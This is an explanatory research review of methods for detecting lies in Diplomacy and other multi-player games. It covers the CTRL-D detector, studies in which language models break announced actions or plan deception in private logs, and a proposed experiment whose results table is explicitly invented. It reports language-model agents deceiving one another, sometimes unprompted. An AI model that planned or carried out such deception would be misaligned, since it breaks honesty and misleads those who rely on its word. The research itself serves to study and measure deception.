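To judge an offer, CTRL-D feeds these three numbers and a numerical representation of the message's wording into a neural network. The researchers trained the network on messages that Diplomacy players had labelled as true or false when sending them, then tested it on 1,000 others, including 80 lies.

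| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3.1, asked directly whether the sender was deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether Cicero's predicted orders fitted the messages | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| An earlier neural network, from Peskov and colleagues | 0.263 | 0.171 |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, so its precision is impressive but uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99%. The researchers also didn't test the same network without Bait, Switch and Edge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CTRL-D's success comes from incentives and how much from the wording.

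The researchers ran a second test on games from a much larger collection that included Cicero. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages there, and reviewers judged 73% of its flags correct. The reviewers compared each proposal with the sender's final orders, so the 73% figure is for broken commitments, which may not have been lies. Without labels from the senders, they couldn't measure how many lies CTRL-D missed.

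CTRL-D doesn't need the final orders, so it could warn Turkey in time. Its main weakness is that it can't assess a message like "I have no plans against you", which neither requests nor promises an order. All three of its formulas need an order that Russia asks Turkey to give, and two of them, Bait and Switch, also need one that Russia promises in return.

Such messages may account for a large share of lies. The researchers sorted the lies in Peskov and colleagues' games by keyword.

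| Category | Keywords | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| False excuses | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| Other | None of the above | 459 |

The researchers report 842 lies in total, but these categories add up to 824. They may have swapped two digits or left out 18 lies. With either total, only about a third of the lies contain a word about moves, and more than half fit none of the named categories.

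The keywords are a rough guide. One message was counted under "withheld information" only because it begins with "Not sure", though it names three places that the sender is covering. Another reads, "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about." Many honest players write the same thing, but this sender labelled it a lie. The message contains no offer for CTRL-D to evaluate.

A researcher could adapt the method to vague reassurances by comparing the value of Russia's best hostile order with that of its best peaceful one. Wongkamjan and colleagues didn't try this. The comparison would show how much Russia stood to gain by attacking, but not whether its reassurance was honest, because an honest Russia in the same position would have the same incentive.

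### Required announcements

Some researchers avoid vague messages by making every player name an action before acting. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues used six simple economic games with three to five players, and assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same choices. The models broke their announcements 56.6% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

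When players announce exact numbers, departures from them are easy to count, but not all are betrayals. In one game, three players share a lake and may each catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose a model announces two fish and the others announce four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches only one and the others keep their word, the lake survives, but the study still counts the model's announcement as a lie.

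The researchers therefore sort broken promises by their effects, which a single overall rate would hide. On average, models broke a promise 73% of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could benefit only at the group's expense.

Because the researchers wrote the announcements, the study can't show whether a model meant to mislead anyone. *When Agents Lie* addresses this by having each model record a private plan and then choose its own announcement. The table applies that paper's three stages to Russia's fleet.

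| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumania | Rumania | Rumania | Honest, and kept |
| Black Sea | Rumania | Black Sea | A planned deception |
| Rumania | Rumania | Black Sea | A change of mind |
| Black Sea | Rumania | Rumania | A lie that turned out true |

Shi and colleagues tested three models in six games of ten rounds each. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the models' departures from their announcements were already in their private plans. For GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, the figure was at least 96% in two games, one about splitting a restaurant bill and one about avoiding a crowded bar. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and depart from nearly all its announcements in another, so these rates don't measure a fixed trait.

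The procedure may also have encouraged planned deception. Shi and colleagues' first prompt contains separate questions about what the model plans to do and what it will announce, which could suggest that the answers might differ. The next prompt shows the model its plan before it writes the announcement, so it is less likely to lose track of the plan and may be more likely to follow it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested whether such results come from the models or from the procedure. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation. The agents exchanged free-form messages, and their prompts did not mention deception or strategy. The researchers found deception in 29% of messages when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 22% when the agents competed and 19% when goals were mixed.

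These results suggest that models can mislead each other without a prompt about deception. Oddly, the highest rate came from agents with aligned goals, who had the least to gain from misleading each other. Some of their messages may have been careless rather than deceitful.

If researchers forbid vagueness, they can't measure how often players would have chosen it, and they may cause more lying. In Serra-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, leaders made false claims less than half as often when they were free to be vague. If Diplomacy players were required to make an announcement, some who would have been evasive might likewise lie outright, and researchers could then overestimate how often players lie in ordinary games.

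The rule is also a problem for honest players who haven't decided on a move. If Russia is waiting to hear from Austria, it must announce a move that it may not make. Letting players announce "undecided" would solve this, but deceivers could also use it to avoid committing themselves.

Players can announce an exact action and still disagree about whether they have promised it. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding. This produced payoff gaps of up to five points, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

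### Direct questions

Turkey can ask, "Which order will you give the Sevastopol fleet this turn?" without needing a rule or a private log. The reply would be one of three kinds.

| Reply | Example | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Order given | "Rumania" | Compare it with the order Russia gives |
| Refused | "I'd rather not say" or "I haven't decided" | Record the reason, and check it against any private plan |
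| Evaded | "Austria is the one I'm worried about" | Record that Russia avoided the question |

Unlike an evasion, which only appears to answer the question, a refusal openly withholds the order. A refusal can still be dishonest, though. If Russia says it hasn't decided where to send its fleet when its private plan already sends it to the Black Sea, Russia has lied, and a researcher can confirm this from the plan.

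It is an open question whether these categories separate honest players from dishonest ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that a tool like CTRL-D could prompt people to question suspicious offers, but they didn't test what the answers would reveal. In the studies of required announcements, the models had no option to refuse.

Researchers could test direct questions with language models. They would stop a game just after Russia writes "I have no plans against you" and privately assign Russia one of three situations, without telling it how to reply: it plans to attack, it has decided on Rumania, or it is waiting for Austria's answer. Turkey would then ask about the fleet, and judges who don't know Russia's situation would classify the answer. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of replaying a turn 120 times at less than $10, so large samples would be affordable.

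Suppose that 120 replays of each situation gave these invented results:

| Russia's situation | Order given | Refused | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to attack | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Has decided on Rumania | 108 | 6 | 6 |
| Is waiting for Austria | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Attackers evade the question 40% of the time, compared with 5% for players who have decided on Rumania, a likelihood ratio of 8. Undecided players who are waiting for Austria evade it 25% of the time, so the ratio between attackers and them is only 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.3. An experiment that left out undecided players would make evasion seem much stronger evidence of an attack than it is.

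In this example, the direct question would be useful even if evasion turned out to be uninformative, because half of the attackers name an order, which a researcher can then check.

In some replays, the experiment would need Turkey to send a friendly message instead of a question, because asking about the Black Sea may make Russia suspect that Turkey wants it and change its orders in response. Researchers would also need to use many different positions, since they can learn little about other turns from 120 replays of one.

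A model may answer differently when its plan is assigned than when it made the plan itself. In a second version, researchers could let the models choose their own plans, ask for those plans before Turkey's question, and sort the answers by plan. They could run that version with people too, since Wongkamjan and colleagues have already had human players enter their intended moves before negotiating.
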